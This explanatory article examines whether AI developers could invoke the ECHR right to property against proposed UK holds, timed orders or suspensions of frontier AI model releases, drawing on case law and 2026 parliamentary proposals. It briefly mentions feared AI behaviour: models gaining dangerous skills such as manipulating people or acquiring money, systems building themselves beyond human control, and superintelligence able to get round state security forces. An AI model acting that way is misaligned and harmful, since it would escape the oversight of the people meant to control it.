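# Can a company use the right to property to challenge a delay to its product's launch? Article 1 of Protocol 1 and UK holds on frontier AI releases

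## What does Article 1 of Protocol 1 protect, and what kind of AI release hold has been proposed?

Article 1 of Protocol 1 (A1P1) to the European Convention on Human Rights protects property. The Convention is a 1950 treaty between the member states of the Council of Europe, a 46-country body separate from the European Union. The right to property was added two years later in a separate protocol because the governments could not agree on its wording in time for the main text. The European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg court) interprets the Convention, and UK courts apply it through the Human Rights Act 1998.

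A1P1 expressly covers companies as well as individuals, and companies use it. An American brewer relied on it in a dispute over a trade mark in Portugal. An Italian television company relied on it after the state gave it a licence but no frequencies to broadcast on. So when a state temporarily keeps a company's product off the market, the company can try to argue that the delay costs it money and that the state has interfered with its property.

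Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now have a practical reason to care how far that argument goes. During 2026, two parliamentary committees, a research institute and a backbench MP all proposed that some UK authority should be able to stop or delay the release of such a model. None of the proposals is law. Each includes some form of release hold, a legal order or rule that stops a developer from making a product available in the UK until a date passes or the developer meets a condition.

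### The wording, the three rules and the order of questions

The first paragraph of A1P1 entitles "every natural or legal person", which includes companies, to the "peaceful enjoyment of his possessions". It forbids the state to take possessions away except "in the public interest" and under conditions provided by law. The second paragraph preserves the state's right to enforce laws that it "deems necessary to control the use of property in accordance with the general interest", and to collect taxes and penalties.

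In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v Sweden* (1982), the Strasbourg court divided this text into three rules. The first is the general principle of peaceful enjoyment. The second covers deprivation, where the owner loses the possession in form or in substance. The third covers control of use, where the owner keeps the possession but the state restricts what the owner may do with it. Courts consider deprivation and control of use first, and apply the general principle to interferences that fit neither. The case itself concerned a kind of hold. Stockholm had kept two properties under expropriation permits, one of them for 23 years, without taking them, and the authorities had banned building on them during that time. The court considered the permits under the general principle and ruled against Sweden.

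Controls on the use of property, like takings, now have to strike a fair balance between the public interest and the burden on the owner. This gives owners more protection than the words "deems necessary" suggest, since those words seem to let the state decide for itself whether a control is necessary. The Strasbourg court described states as "sole judges" of necessity in *Marckx v Belgium* in 1979, but it has since moved away from that position.

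Courts work through a claim in a fairly fixed order, which the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 1 of Protocol No. 1* (2025) also follows. The court's registry prepares the guide, a digest of case law that does not bind the judges. A court first asks whether the claimant has a possession, whether the state has interfered with it, and which of the three rules the interference falls under. It then asks whether the interference had a proper basis in law, served a public interest and struck a fair balance. UK courts assess fair balance with a four-stage proportionality test. They allow ministers, regulators and Parliament some latitude at each step that calls for judgment.

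A claim under Article 1 of Protocol 1 fails if the claimant has no "possession". The meaning of that word does not depend on what national law calls property, and it extends well beyond physical things. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of its cases, it covers existing possessions and also assets, including legal claims, in which the claimant has at least a "legitimate expectation". Even a right that the state may revoke can count until the state revokes it. However, a model that has never been on sale in the UK has earned no income there, and much depends on whether a court sees the developer's loss as damage to something it already has or as the loss of something it hoped to gain.

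### How the Human Rights Act puts A1P1 to work

A developer would start in a UK court, not in Strasbourg. Section 6 of the Human Rights Act makes it unlawful for public authorities, including ministers and regulators, to act incompatibly with a Convention right. If a regulator ordered a developer to hold back a model and the order breached A1P1, the High Court could quash it, unless an Act of Parliament had left the regulator no choice.

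Section 2 requires UK courts to take Strasbourg judgments into account. They don't have to follow them, though in practice they nearly always follow a clear and consistent line of judgments. Section 3 requires courts to read legislation compatibly with Convention rights so far as possible, so they might well interpret a loosely worded power to "delay deployment" more narrowly than its wording suggests.

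Courts cannot quash an Act of Parliament. Under section 4, the higher courts can declare an Act incompatible with a Convention right, but the Act stays in force and Parliament decides whether to change it. A developer could therefore win a declaration while its product stays on hold. Courts can quash regulations that ministers make under an Act, unless that Act makes the breach unavoidable.

This gives the drafting of a hold a great deal of legal weight. Suppose the delay is six months either way. If a regulator chooses it for a particular model, a court can set it aside. If Parliament writes the same six months into a statute, no UK court can. The developer could still complain to the Strasbourg court after exhausting its remedies at home, and a judgment there would bind the UK in international law, but the Strasbourg court cannot strike down an Act either. (Money is a separate matter, and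 winning the argument does not guarantee any.)

Both the Convention and the Human Rights Act still bind the UK in December 2026. In October 2025 the Conservative Party adopted a policy of leaving the Convention and repealing the Act, and Reform UK has promised to do the same. The Labour government has kept the UK in the Convention, and the changes it announced in November 2025 concerned immigration cases and did not affect the right to property. A state that wants to leave must give six months' notice, and it remains responsible for what it did before its withdrawal took effect. A hold in 2027 would therefore almost certainly have to satisfy A1P1. That is much less certain after the next general election, due by August 2029.

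### What the UK can do about a release today

At present a developer has very little to challenge. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier AI models by agreement with the companies that build them. It has no statutory power, and regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block the release of those they think pose unacceptable risks, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a September 2026 press release from the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Earlier that year the committee questioned three of the regulators closest to the subject: the communications regulator Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that none of them can refuse a new AI product or approve it in advance.

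Those regulators do have powers over particular uses. For example, the Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully, which would in effect halt some products. But no UK statute lets anyone hold back a frontier AI model because the model itself looks dangerous.

The government relies on persuasion instead. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, which reported the speech, also said that AISI had again obtained access to major US models before their release. Companies grant this access and can withhold it. The arrangement raises almost no issue under A1P1, because a developer that waits for AISI's results has chosen to wait.

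### Who has proposed a hold

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that researches data and AI, called for a dedicated regulator in July 2026. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the institute wants the regulator to be able to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it finds harm. The institute argues that AISI does good technical work but has no regulator to refer a risk to when it identifies one.

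On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, published a report calling for a new AI Bill and a single oversight body. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need prior approval, and the new body could prohibit a launch or order a system off the market if it found unacceptable risks. AISI would become a statutory body, and developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to it. The committee's job includes checking government bills against Convention rights, but its report concentrated on three areas that concern people affected by AI (discrimination, privacy and access to a remedy) and not on developers' right to property.

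In November the Commons committee that covers business and science published *Guardrails for Growth*, which calls for legislation in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. According to a summary by the technology-law society SCL, the regulator could require outside checks of developers' safety claims, halt risky training runs and tests, delay or ban a model's deployment, and shut down a service whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting limits. Developers had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it. The MPs also said that firms are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence and "with what right of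 challenge", which is the closest any of these proposals comes to the subject of A1P1.

Unlike these three bodies, the campaign group ControlAI has drafted a law. On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced a bill in the Commons based on the group's work (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026; Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). ControlAI published its own draft as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and the text before Parliament may differ from it.

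Most of that draft concerns a permanent ban with no date or condition attached, which is more drastic than a release hold. It would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI system that could seriously damage UK security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A company that broke the ban would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A court would also have to order the forfeiture of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and, as a rule, their destruction. However, a minister could use some of the enforcement powers later in the draft against models that fall short of superintelligence.

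### Three kinds of hold

Put together, the proposals contain three different instruments, and a developer would stand in a different position under each.

A clearance rule bans the launch of any covered model until an authority approves it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed this for high-risk systems, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's conditions for public release could work in much the same way. Medicines already need this kind of approval, and at the committee's hearing in February the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti made the comparison, saying that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. A clearance rule applies to every developer in the category, so none can complain of being singled out, and it takes effect before the company has any UK customers for the new model. The hold has no fixed end date and lasts until the regulator decides, so a slow regulator can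 prolong it without making an order.

A timed order stops one named model, or one developer, for a set period. The power to "delay" deployment in *Guardrails for Growth* would presumably work like this, though the committee left the details to a future bill. Clause 29 of the ControlAI draft shows what they might look like. The Home Secretary could give a developer an "emergency direction" if they reasonably believed that one of the system's listed dangerous skills had reached or was approaching a level that posed a material risk to UK security, and that the direction was necessary to prevent or limit that risk. The listed skills include cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and designing weapons. The direction could require the developer to "cease or modify a specified activity", which seems wide enough to cover a launch.

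Such a direction could last up to six months. The Home Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to six months each time, after reviewing it and laying reasons before Parliament. Before giving or renewing a direction, the Home Secretary would have to consider how severe and imminent the risk is, how the direction would affect the developer's lawful activities, and whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. These requirements seem drafted with a proportionality challenge in mind. But clause 29 expressly allows the Home Secretary to give a direction to a developer that has broken no rule.

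A suspension takes a model that is already on sale off the market. *Guardrails for Growth* and the Joint Committee on Human Rights both included this power. Clause 26 of the ControlAI draft contains a version of it, which would let the Home Secretary order a person to stop an activity. The Home Secretary must reasonably believe both that the person has broken the Act, or is likely to, and that continuing the activity creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The clause sets no maximum period and, unlike clause 29, does not require the Home Secretary to consider milder measures.

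In May 2026, Sobel had proposed a blunter power, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that data centre operators would have been given as much notice as possible and a chance to challenge the decision in the High Court. The ControlAI draft provides neither a right of appeal nor compensation, so a developer would have to rely on judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging a government decision.

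Suspension seems to interfere with the most that A1P1 could protect, because the developer already has paying customers, signed contracts and a reputation built on the product. But suspension doesn't work if the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download. There is then no service to switch off, and SCL notes evidence to the Commons committee that some models cannot be reliably recalled after wide copying. To have any control over those models, a government has to act before release, through a clearance rule or a timed order, when it is harder for the developer to claim that it has lost an existing possession.

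The ControlAI draft also has a gap that affects the companies most likely to face a hold. Disobeying a direction would be an offence only if the activities take place in the UK, and clause 38 treats them as taking place there if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps does. A developer that trains and runs its model in the United States and sells access to British customers over the internet may well fall outside the offence. To cover American developers, a hold would need wording tied to supply in the UK market.

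### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Sobel's bill has not progressed. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law but provides no government time to pass it. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking for support, and the government answered that the bill was not the right approach, Stan reported. The Commons had set its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November, but apparently no debate took place. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a backbench debate on 19 November as the first that the Commons chamber had held on the subject, which could hardly be right if MPs had debated the bill six days earlier. That would be normal, because the Commons takes most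 backbench bills on a few Fridays a year and never reaches many of them.

The government's tone has changed more than its position. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted in September that the government had rejected a kill switch. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The deadline for answering the Joint Committee on Human Rights then passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

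At the start of December Burnham warned that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which systems could build themselves without human control. The measures in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* are an international agreement under the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, a new Cabinet committee, and a request that companies be transparent and work with AISI. One of the four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other countries to accept is that independent experts check how developers manage risk. The measures do not include a domestic power to stop a release.

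The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, is the only relevant bill that the government has said it will pass. In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko has proposed amendments to it on statutory powers for AISI. Other peers want a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government was still rejecting in October, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The quickest way to introduce a release hold would probably be an amendment like Tarassenko's, since the alternative is an AI bill that ministers have not promised.

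## Can a foreign developer bring a claim at all?

Most companies that build frontier AI models are American or Chinese, so the claimant in a dispute over a UK hold would probably be foreign. Nationality alone does not prevent a claim. The cases in the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Business and Human Rights* (2026) include complaints by a Panamanian company against Romania and by the American chip company Rambus against Germany. Even a state-owned company can apply if it operates like an ordinary business. The Court rejected Turkey's objection to an application from a shipping line wholly owned by the Iranian state, because the line came under ordinary company law and had no public powers.

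A foreign developer must pass two tests before it can argue about property. First, it must be within the UK's jurisdiction, because Article 1 of the Convention (a different provision from A1P1) requires states to secure Convention rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction". Second, it must be a "victim", which means that the hold affects it directly, not just another company that it owns or trades with. The Human Rights Act applies the same victim test in UK courts.

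Parliament can stop a foreign company from doing business in Britain without bringing it within the UK's "jurisdiction" in the special sense used by the Convention. A foreign developer may therefore have to obey a hold that it has no Convention right to challenge, as a Belarusian construction company found when it challenged UK sanctions.

### The Dana Astra case

The company Dana Astra is building Minsk World, a $3.5 billion development in the centre of the Belarusian capital. It also paid $2 million to sponsor the country's Olympic committee. In December 2020 the Foreign Secretary put the company on the UK sanctions list because of the sponsorship, and in 2023 added its construction business as a second reason. The listing froze any UK assets it had and stopped anyone in the UK from supplying it with money. Dana Astra conceded in court that it had no UK assets, office or business.

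Dana Astra argued that the UK had brought it within its jurisdiction simply by imposing sanctions on it. Mr Justice Saini rejected this in the High Court in February 2025. He relied on two recent Strasbourg judgments, one about people who had applied for Belgian visas from abroad and one about the effects of climate change. In both, the Strasbourg court held that a state does not acquire jurisdiction over people abroad just because its decisions affect them, however seriously. The state must control the person, not just the person's interests. Dana Astra did not claim to fall within any of the exceptions, such as when a state's army occupies foreign territory or its agents take someone into custody abroad.

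The company's other argument was about goodwill, the value a business has already built up through its reputation and customers. It raised this argument late in the case and changed it several times. It said that the listing harmed its goodwill in the UK and abroad, and prevented it from doing business here "now and in the future". Saini found that the company had no goodwill in the UK to harm. At most, the listing stopped it from starting a business that might earn an income, and its own barrister accepted that A1P1 does not protect that.

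In *Dana Astra IOOO v Secretary of State* (2026), the company told the Court of Appeal that it had lost a "marketable bundle of business interests". The court unanimously dismissed the appeal. Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing adopted Saini's reasoning on goodwill and said that she could not improve on it. Lord Justice Bean wrote, more bluntly, that basing jurisdiction on possible goodwill in a business that did not yet exist was an invitation "not to run ahead of the Strasbourg jurisprudence, but flatly to contradict it". If the argument were right, every company in the world that wanted British customers would have Convention rights against the UK.

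The UK Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal on 29 July 2026 because there was no arguable point of law, according to its case summary, *Dana Astra IOOO v Secretary of State*. The Court of Appeal's decision therefore binds the High Court, where a developer would have to start.

In *No interest and no goodwill* (2025), a commentary written before the appeal, the barristers Barnes, Yeo and Branfield doubted whether the visa and climate cases were a good guide to sanctions, since a government that lists a company has chosen to target it. They also pointed to a tension in the government's case, which justified the listing by the pressure that sanctions would put on Dana Astra and similar companies, even though there was nothing in the UK to freeze. A developer could make the same complaint about being singled out if an order named it and its model. The complaint would probably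 fail below the Supreme Court, because Dana Astra's lawyers told the Court of Appeal that the UK had intended to affect the company, and they still lost.

A company in this position can still ask for judicial review on ordinary grounds. Saini held that there is no common law right to do business in the UK, but the government needs legal authority for acts that harm a business. A court can also set a decision aside if it is irrational or if the minister acted for an improper purpose, ignored something relevant or followed an unfair procedure. This is weaker protection, because the judges don't decide for themselves whether the measure was proportionate. There is also almost no protection against a delay that Parliament has written into an Act.

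### How far does the ruling reach?

The Court of Appeal's ruling concerned a company with "no presence, business or assets" in the UK. A developer is in the same position if it has never sold anything here and was planning to serve its first British users from data centres in the United States. It could not use A1P1 to challenge a timed order. It probably couldn't use it to challenge a clearance rule either, though this requires a short inference from the Belgian case. A developer applying to a UK regulator for approval would resemble the visa applicants in that case, who did not come within Belgium's jurisdiction by asking to be let in.

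A developer that already has paying customers in the UK but serves them from abroad is in a much less certain position. The judges did not have to consider such a company, and Bean wrote of a business "yet to be started in the UK". The developer could also use an argument from trade mark law. In *Starbucks (HK) v British Sky Broadcasting* in 2015, the Supreme Court held that a foreign business can have goodwill in the UK if it has customers here, even without an office. That case was about companies that trade on each other's names and did not concern the Convention, but it suggests that goodwill among British subscribers is located in Britain.

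The government would answer that the company itself is still in California and that the UK controls only its interests. It could also cite Saini's response to Dana Astra's complaint that its lawyers needed a licence before they could receive their fees. He doubted whether a restriction on sending money into the UK interfered with any possession here. A hold that prevents an American service from reaching British users looks rather similar.

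An older case helps the developer more. In 2009 the Treasury ordered the UK financial sector to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. The bank then claimed about $4 billion in damages under the Human Rights Act. McNair International's *Preliminary Issues Determined in Bank Mellat Damages Claim* describes the bank's complaint that it could no longer make profitable use of goodwill it had established in the UK. The Supreme Court had already ruled the order unlawful, and Allen & Overy, a law firm, reports that the Treasury admitted interfering with the bank's possessions. So a foreign company with real UK business has relied on A1P1 successfully. However, Bank Mellat also had money on deposit with a British subsidiary, and the case doesn't establish that having UK customers would have been enough on its own.

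A foreign developer whose only connection to the UK is its customers there seems to have a reasonable case for jurisdiction if the government suspends a service those customers already use. Its case is weaker if the customers keep the existing model and the hold delays only its successor.

Physical assets in the UK make jurisdiction easier to establish. In *Bosphorus v Ireland* (2005), Irish authorities seized an aircraft leased by a Turkish airline. The Strasbourg court held that the airline was within Irish jurisdiction because the seizure took place in Ireland, although it rejected the claim for other reasons. Nobody disputed jurisdiction when the UK government detained a superyacht in London and its owners took their case to the UK Supreme Court.

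Having servers in a UK data centre may not be enough for a foreign developer to challenge a hold. The reasoning in *Bosphorus* and *Dana Astra* suggests that the measure must affect the UK asset the developer relies on, though neither court had to decide the point. An asset freeze affects everything the developer has in the UK, whereas a hold on one model leaves it free to run its servers, use its UK trade marks and sell its older models. Signed contracts are more useful than servers for bringing a claim. If a British bank has already agreed to buy access to the new model, the hold prevents the developer from performing that contract.

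A British developer is clearly within the UK's jurisdiction, and so is a subsidiary incorporated and operating in the UK. For a foreign group with a British subsidiary, the difficulty is working out which company has suffered the loss.

### Which company is the victim?

The European Court of Human Rights allows a company to complain before harm occurs only if the harm is "sufficiently certain and imminent", and suspicion is not enough. Once a clearance rule is in force, a developer with a finished model and a launch date could probably meet this standard, but one that merely fears the Home Secretary might one day make an order against it could not.

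A company and its shareholders are different people in law, even when the shareholders ultimately bear the loss. The Strasbourg court set out the rule in *Agrotexim and Others v Greece* in 1995. The applicants were six companies that together owned 51.35% of a brewery, according to the European Commission of Human Rights, which screened applications at the time. The city of Athens had taken steps towards expropriating two of the brewery's sites, and the six companies complained that this had reduced the value of their shares. The court held that any victim was the brewery, not its shareholders. Shareholders may disagree with one another or with the managers about whether to sue, and in an insolvency the creditors' interests come first. The result might have been different if Athens had interfered with the applicants' own rights as shareholders, such as their right to vote at meetings.

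Owning nearly all of the company doesn't change this. In *Albert and Others v. Hungary* (2020), 237 people who held 98% of one savings bank and about 88% of another challenged a Hungarian law that put both banks under central supervision and took away much of their autonomy. The Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber unanimously declared their complaint inadmissible because the law was aimed at the banks and affected the shareholders only indirectly.

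There are two exceptions. Shareholders can apply if it is practically impossible for the company to apply itself, for example because the state has taken control of its management. An owner can also apply if it and the company are so closely identified that there is no risk of conflict between them. This second exception usually covers one person and their company, but it can cover a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary, so it could matter to AI developers. Its practical value is limited because, when a company and its owner both apply, the Strasbourg court has usually accepted the company's complaint and rejected the owner's.

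UK courts follow much the same rule. Bank Mellat owned 60% of a British bank and claimed 60% of the earnings that bank lost when the Treasury's order stopped it from dealing with its parent. The High Court allowed that part of the claim to proceed in 2015, reasoning that the order was aimed at the parent and the subsidiary could not sue. The Court of Appeal reversed this a year later. UK Human Rights Blog's *Bank Mellat's $4bn claim* (2016) explains that the subsidiary was a victim in its own right and could have sued, so its parent could not sue in its place. Under this decision, if a hold names only the American developer of an AI model, the developer's British subsidiary can probably still sue for the business it loses. However, the Counter-Terrorism Act expressly allowed anyone affected by the Treasury's order to go to court, and a future AI Act might not do the same.

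Suppose an American parent owns a model and a British subsidiary sells access to it. British customers pay the subsidiary £100 million a year, and the subsidiary pays its parent £90 million of that to use the model. A year's hold costs the subsidiary £10 million. The subsidiary can easily bring a claim, but only for that £10 million. The other £90 million is the parent's own loss, so the shareholder rule doesn't prevent it from claiming, but the parent has to show that it is within the UK's jurisdiction. Its shares in the subsidiary are an asset in the UK, but a hold doesn't affect its rights as a shareholder. The parent would do better to rely on any UK goodwill or contracts of its own.

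The group cannot solve the problem by transferring the parent's complaint to the subsidiary after the event. In 2011 the Strasbourg court turned away a Dutch insurer that had taken over a client's human rights claim by contract, because the right to complain to the court cannot be sold. Transferring the underlying business is different. If the parent gave its subsidiary a long-term, exclusive right to sell the model in the UK well before any hold, the subsidiary would have more of its own to lose. But a judge might well think that a transfer made after ministers had announced the hold was designed to get round the case law on jurisdiction, as Saini thought Dana Astra's goodwill argument was.

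## Does expected revenue count as a possession?

A company challenging a hold must say which of its possessions the hold has affected. Lost sales are not enough on their own, because the Strasbourg court treats future income as a possession only when the business has already earned it or has an enforceable legal claim to it. A1P1 protects what people already have and does not give them a right to acquire more.

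Goodwill, however, can be a possession, even though a good reputation is worth money mainly because it will bring in future customers. Courts have tried for forty years to separate goodwill from future income, and several judges have admitted that they find it hard. For a company whose product is on hold, this distinction can decide whether most of its loss counts as the loss of a possession.

### Accountants and gun dealers

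In *Van Marle v the Netherlands* (1986), the Dutch authorities refused to register several accountants as certified accountants. Their income and the value of their practices fell. The Strasbourg court held that the accountants had built up a clientele "by dint of their own work", that this clientele was an asset, and that the refusal had interfered with it. The court can't have required clients to be contractually bound to stay, because clients can normally leave an accountant whenever they like.

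Two British cases in 2000 went the other way. Parliament had banned handguns after the Dunblane school shooting, and Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd, a firearms distributor, complained that the ban had damaged its business. The company measured its "goodwill" by its profits. The Strasbourg court found that the complaint fell outside A1P1 to the extent that it concerned a loss in the business's value caused by lower future earnings. The court used the same wording to reject a similar complaint from other handgun businesses in *Denimark Ltd v United Kingdom*.

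In these two rulings, the court excluded only the part of the dealers' complaints that rested on future income. It accepted that they had also complained about goodwill in the proper sense and about the reduced value of their assets, but it gave no method for separating these from future income.

### What a business is worth today

In *Nicholds v Security Industry Authority* (2006), Kenneth Parker QC, an English barrister sitting as a deputy High Court judge, tried to define goodwill. The case was about door supervisors who could no longer work because the regulator had refused them licences over past convictions. Drawing on a corporate finance textbook, Parker suggested that goodwill in the Strasbourg cases means the value of a business as a going concern, which modern finance theory calculates by adding up the cash the business should generate in future and discounting it to the present.

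Discounting reflects the fact that £1 next year is worth less than £1 now. Suppose a company expects its UK business to produce £10 million a year in cash, after costs, for three years, and investors want a return of 10% a year. The business is worth:

£10m ÷ 1.1 + £10m ÷ 1.1² + £10m ÷ 1.1³ = £9.09m + £8.26m + £7.51m = £24.87m (after rounding)

Now suppose the state keeps the product off the market for the first year, and the company never recovers those sales. The first £9.09 million disappears and the business is worth £15.78 million. The company could say that the state has destroyed more than a third of an existing asset. The government could say that it has only stopped the company from earning £10 million that it had not yet earned. Both are describing the same loss. (If the three years of sales simply started a year late, the business would lose only £2.26 million in value. That is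 little comfort to the developer of a frontier AI model, which rivals may have overtaken by then.)

Parker thought A1P1 protects only some expected income. In his view, a business has goodwill only if its owners have organised it so that somebody could buy its future cash flows. Plumbers can form a company, contract to work through it and then sell it, but barristers at the time could not form partnerships or companies, so they had nothing to sell. Parker put this difference down "largely, if not wholly" to organisation. He saw that it was a little odd, since a ban on working would do the same economic harm to a barrister as to a firm of plumbers. But he thought the case law required it, because the Convention protects "assets which have a monetary value, not economic interests as such".

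That definition would suit an AI developer very well, because such a company can clearly be sold, and an investor would be paying mostly for income from customers the company does not yet have.

### The doctor and the hunt supporters

A year later, in *R (Malik) v Waltham Forest NHS Primary Care Trust*, the Court of Appeal held that a GP had not lost a possession when an NHS trust unlawfully suspended him from its list of doctors allowed to work locally. Dr Malik's place on the list was personal and not transferable, and the law did not allow him to sell the goodwill of an NHS practice. Lord Justice Moses accepted that goodwill is "undoubtedly" a possession if its owner can sell it, even though its price reflects future profits. Malik's reputation was worth only what it would help him to earn, so a complaint that the suspension had damaged it was really a complaint about future income.

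Lord Justice Rix agreed with the result but was less comfortable with the reasoning. He said the distinction might turn out to be "difficult, possibly even unworkable", because the present value of any business reflects what it will earn. He also doubted the obvious solution of asking whether the goodwill has a market. An accountant's or lawyer's client base may be hard to sell, yet the Strasbourg court had protected clientele in *Van Marle*.

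Malik then took his case to Strasbourg and lost in 2012. The court repeated what it had told the gun dealers. It accepted that having fewer patients could reduce the value of a medical practice's goodwill, but said a fall in market value made no difference to Malik because he was not allowed to sell the goodwill.

The House of Lords considered the point in *R (Countryside Alliance) v Attorney General* (2007), a challenge to the ban on hunting with dogs. Some of the claimants made their living from hunting. The Court of Appeal had already refused to treat a self-employed person's livelihood as something halfway between goodwill and future income. Lord Bingham approved of *Malik*, called Parker's analysis "very convincing", and confirmed that A1P1 does not cover income unless a person has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it. He added that he did not find the case law very clear. Lady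 Hale gave a more practical reason for the rule. All sorts of laws reduce demand for somebody's services, and she did not think governments should usually have to justify them under A1P1. She said there is "no Convention right to continue to enjoy a particular level of trade".

So by 2007 the UK's highest court had endorsed both the rule that future income is not a possession and a definition of goodwill consisting entirely of future cash flows. As Rix had pointed out, no court had yet had to decide which of a real company's revenue was future income and which was goodwill.

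### The solar subsidy case

The courts had to answer this question in a case about solar panels. From April 2010, a government scheme required electricity suppliers to pay small producers of solar power a fixed rate for 25 years, with increases for inflation. The government had designed the rate to give investors a return of about 5%. Panels then became cheaper much faster than it had expected, and investors regularly reported returns of 10% or more.

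On 31 October 2011 the Department of Energy and Climate Change proposed to cut the rate for new installations from as much as 43.3p per kilowatt-hour to as much as 21p. Installers had been working towards a cut-off date of 1 April 2012 for the higher rate, but the department proposed to bring it forward to 12 December 2011, six weeks away. It expected to save about £1.6 billion. The courts ruled within three months that the department had no power to bring the date forward, and the change never went ahead. By then, installers had abandoned many projects that they could not finish by December. Nineteen claimants sued under A1P1 for about £195 million in total, with claims ranging from £233,000 to more than £27 million.

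The courts decided the main legal questions before any trial, on facts both sides agreed to assume. Mr Justice Coulson gave the first ruling in the High Court case *Breyer Group Plc & Ors v Department of Energy and Climate Change* (2014). The government appealed on interference, justification and damages, and the companies appealed because they thought Coulson had defined possessions too narrowly. The Court of Appeal dismissed the companies' appeal in *Dept for Energy and Climate Change and Breyer Group PLC & oths* (2015), which lawyers call *Breyer*.

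One of the claimants, HomeSun, installed panels on people's roofs under a lease and collected the subsidy itself. Its claim is useful because the company had sorted its deals into five groups by how far each had got by 31 October 2011. For the first three groups, it also used past conversion rates to estimate how many deals would have become working installations by the original cut-off date.

| What HomeSun had on 31 October 2011 | Number | Installations it expected by the cut-off | Was it a possession? |
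|---|---|---|---|
| Leases that customers had requested, and HomeSun had sent out, after successful surveys | 5,703 | 3,415 (60%) | No |
| Leases that only the customer had signed | 1,774 | 1,430 (81%) | Generally no |
| Leases that both sides had signed, with no working system yet | 1,974 | 1,923 (97%) | Yes, in principle |
| Working systems, for which HomeSun applied for the subsidy later | 1,441 | Already installed | Yes, but the proposal did not affect them |
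| Working systems, for which HomeSun had already applied | 2,539 | Already installed | Yes, but the proposal did not affect them |

HomeSun accepted that it could not claim for the last two groups, which kept the higher rate. The argument was about the other three.

Coulson called the first group "a hope, and no more". He found the second the hardest to "pigeon-hole". English law sometimes treats two companies as already having a contract when they have settled everything important and are still arguing over details, and he left HomeSun free to prove that this was true of some of these leases. Otherwise the leases weren't binding, and the income from them was future income. The companies' lawyers had urged him to look instead at commercial reality, such as how far the negotiations had gone or whether a company was the preferred bidder. He refused, because a contract that the parties might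 or might not have agreed was not an asset, however promising it looked.

The likelihood of an installation therefore had very little effect on whether a lease counted as a possession. HomeSun expected four out of five of the leases in the second group to become installations, but those leases still did not count. Of the 6,768 installations it expected from the three disputed groups, 4,845 (about 72%) would have come from leases that HomeSun had not signed.

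The companies also argued that they had a legitimate expectation of the higher rate, because the department had repeatedly assured investors that it would not change the rates retrospectively. Coulson held that this was not a "trump card" that could turn future income into a possession. The expectation had to attach to a property right that the company already enjoyed, so the argument again depended on the signed contracts. HomeSun's barrister conceded on appeal that he could not win on expectation if he lost on goodwill, though he kept the right to argue the point in a higher court. A developer would face the same difficulty if it had relied on a minister's statement that the UK would not delay AI releases. The statement might help to protect deals the developer had already signed, but not those it hoped to sign.

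### Which contracts count

A signed contract does not always count as a possession. In 2008 the Court of Appeal rejected Dr Murungaru's claim that his contract for private medical treatment in England was a possession, because he could not transfer it or turn it into money, and it had no present economic value. In 2007, in *Paeffgen v Germany*, the Strasbourg court had accepted that a company's contracts for thousands of internet domain names were possessions, because the company could use the names to sell advertising or services, or sell the right to use them. Germany still won, because the court found the interference justified. Both courts asked whether the contract was an asset. Coulson thought the signed solar contracts easily met this test on the assumed facts.

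The government argued that a company with an enforceable contract should sue its customer rather than the state, and that a contract the customer was free to leave was worth nothing and so was not an asset. Coulson rejected both arguments. A valid contract with a clear economic value is an asset whatever its terms say about termination, although it may be worth less if the customer can leave easily. Nor should the government, having caused the problem, be able to make a company sue its own customers, who might have gone bankrupt for the same reason.

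This matters for software because businesses often buy it on contracts they can end at short notice. After *Breyer*, the government could not dismiss such a contract just because the customer might have left, but it could still argue that the contract was worth at most the income from the notice period.

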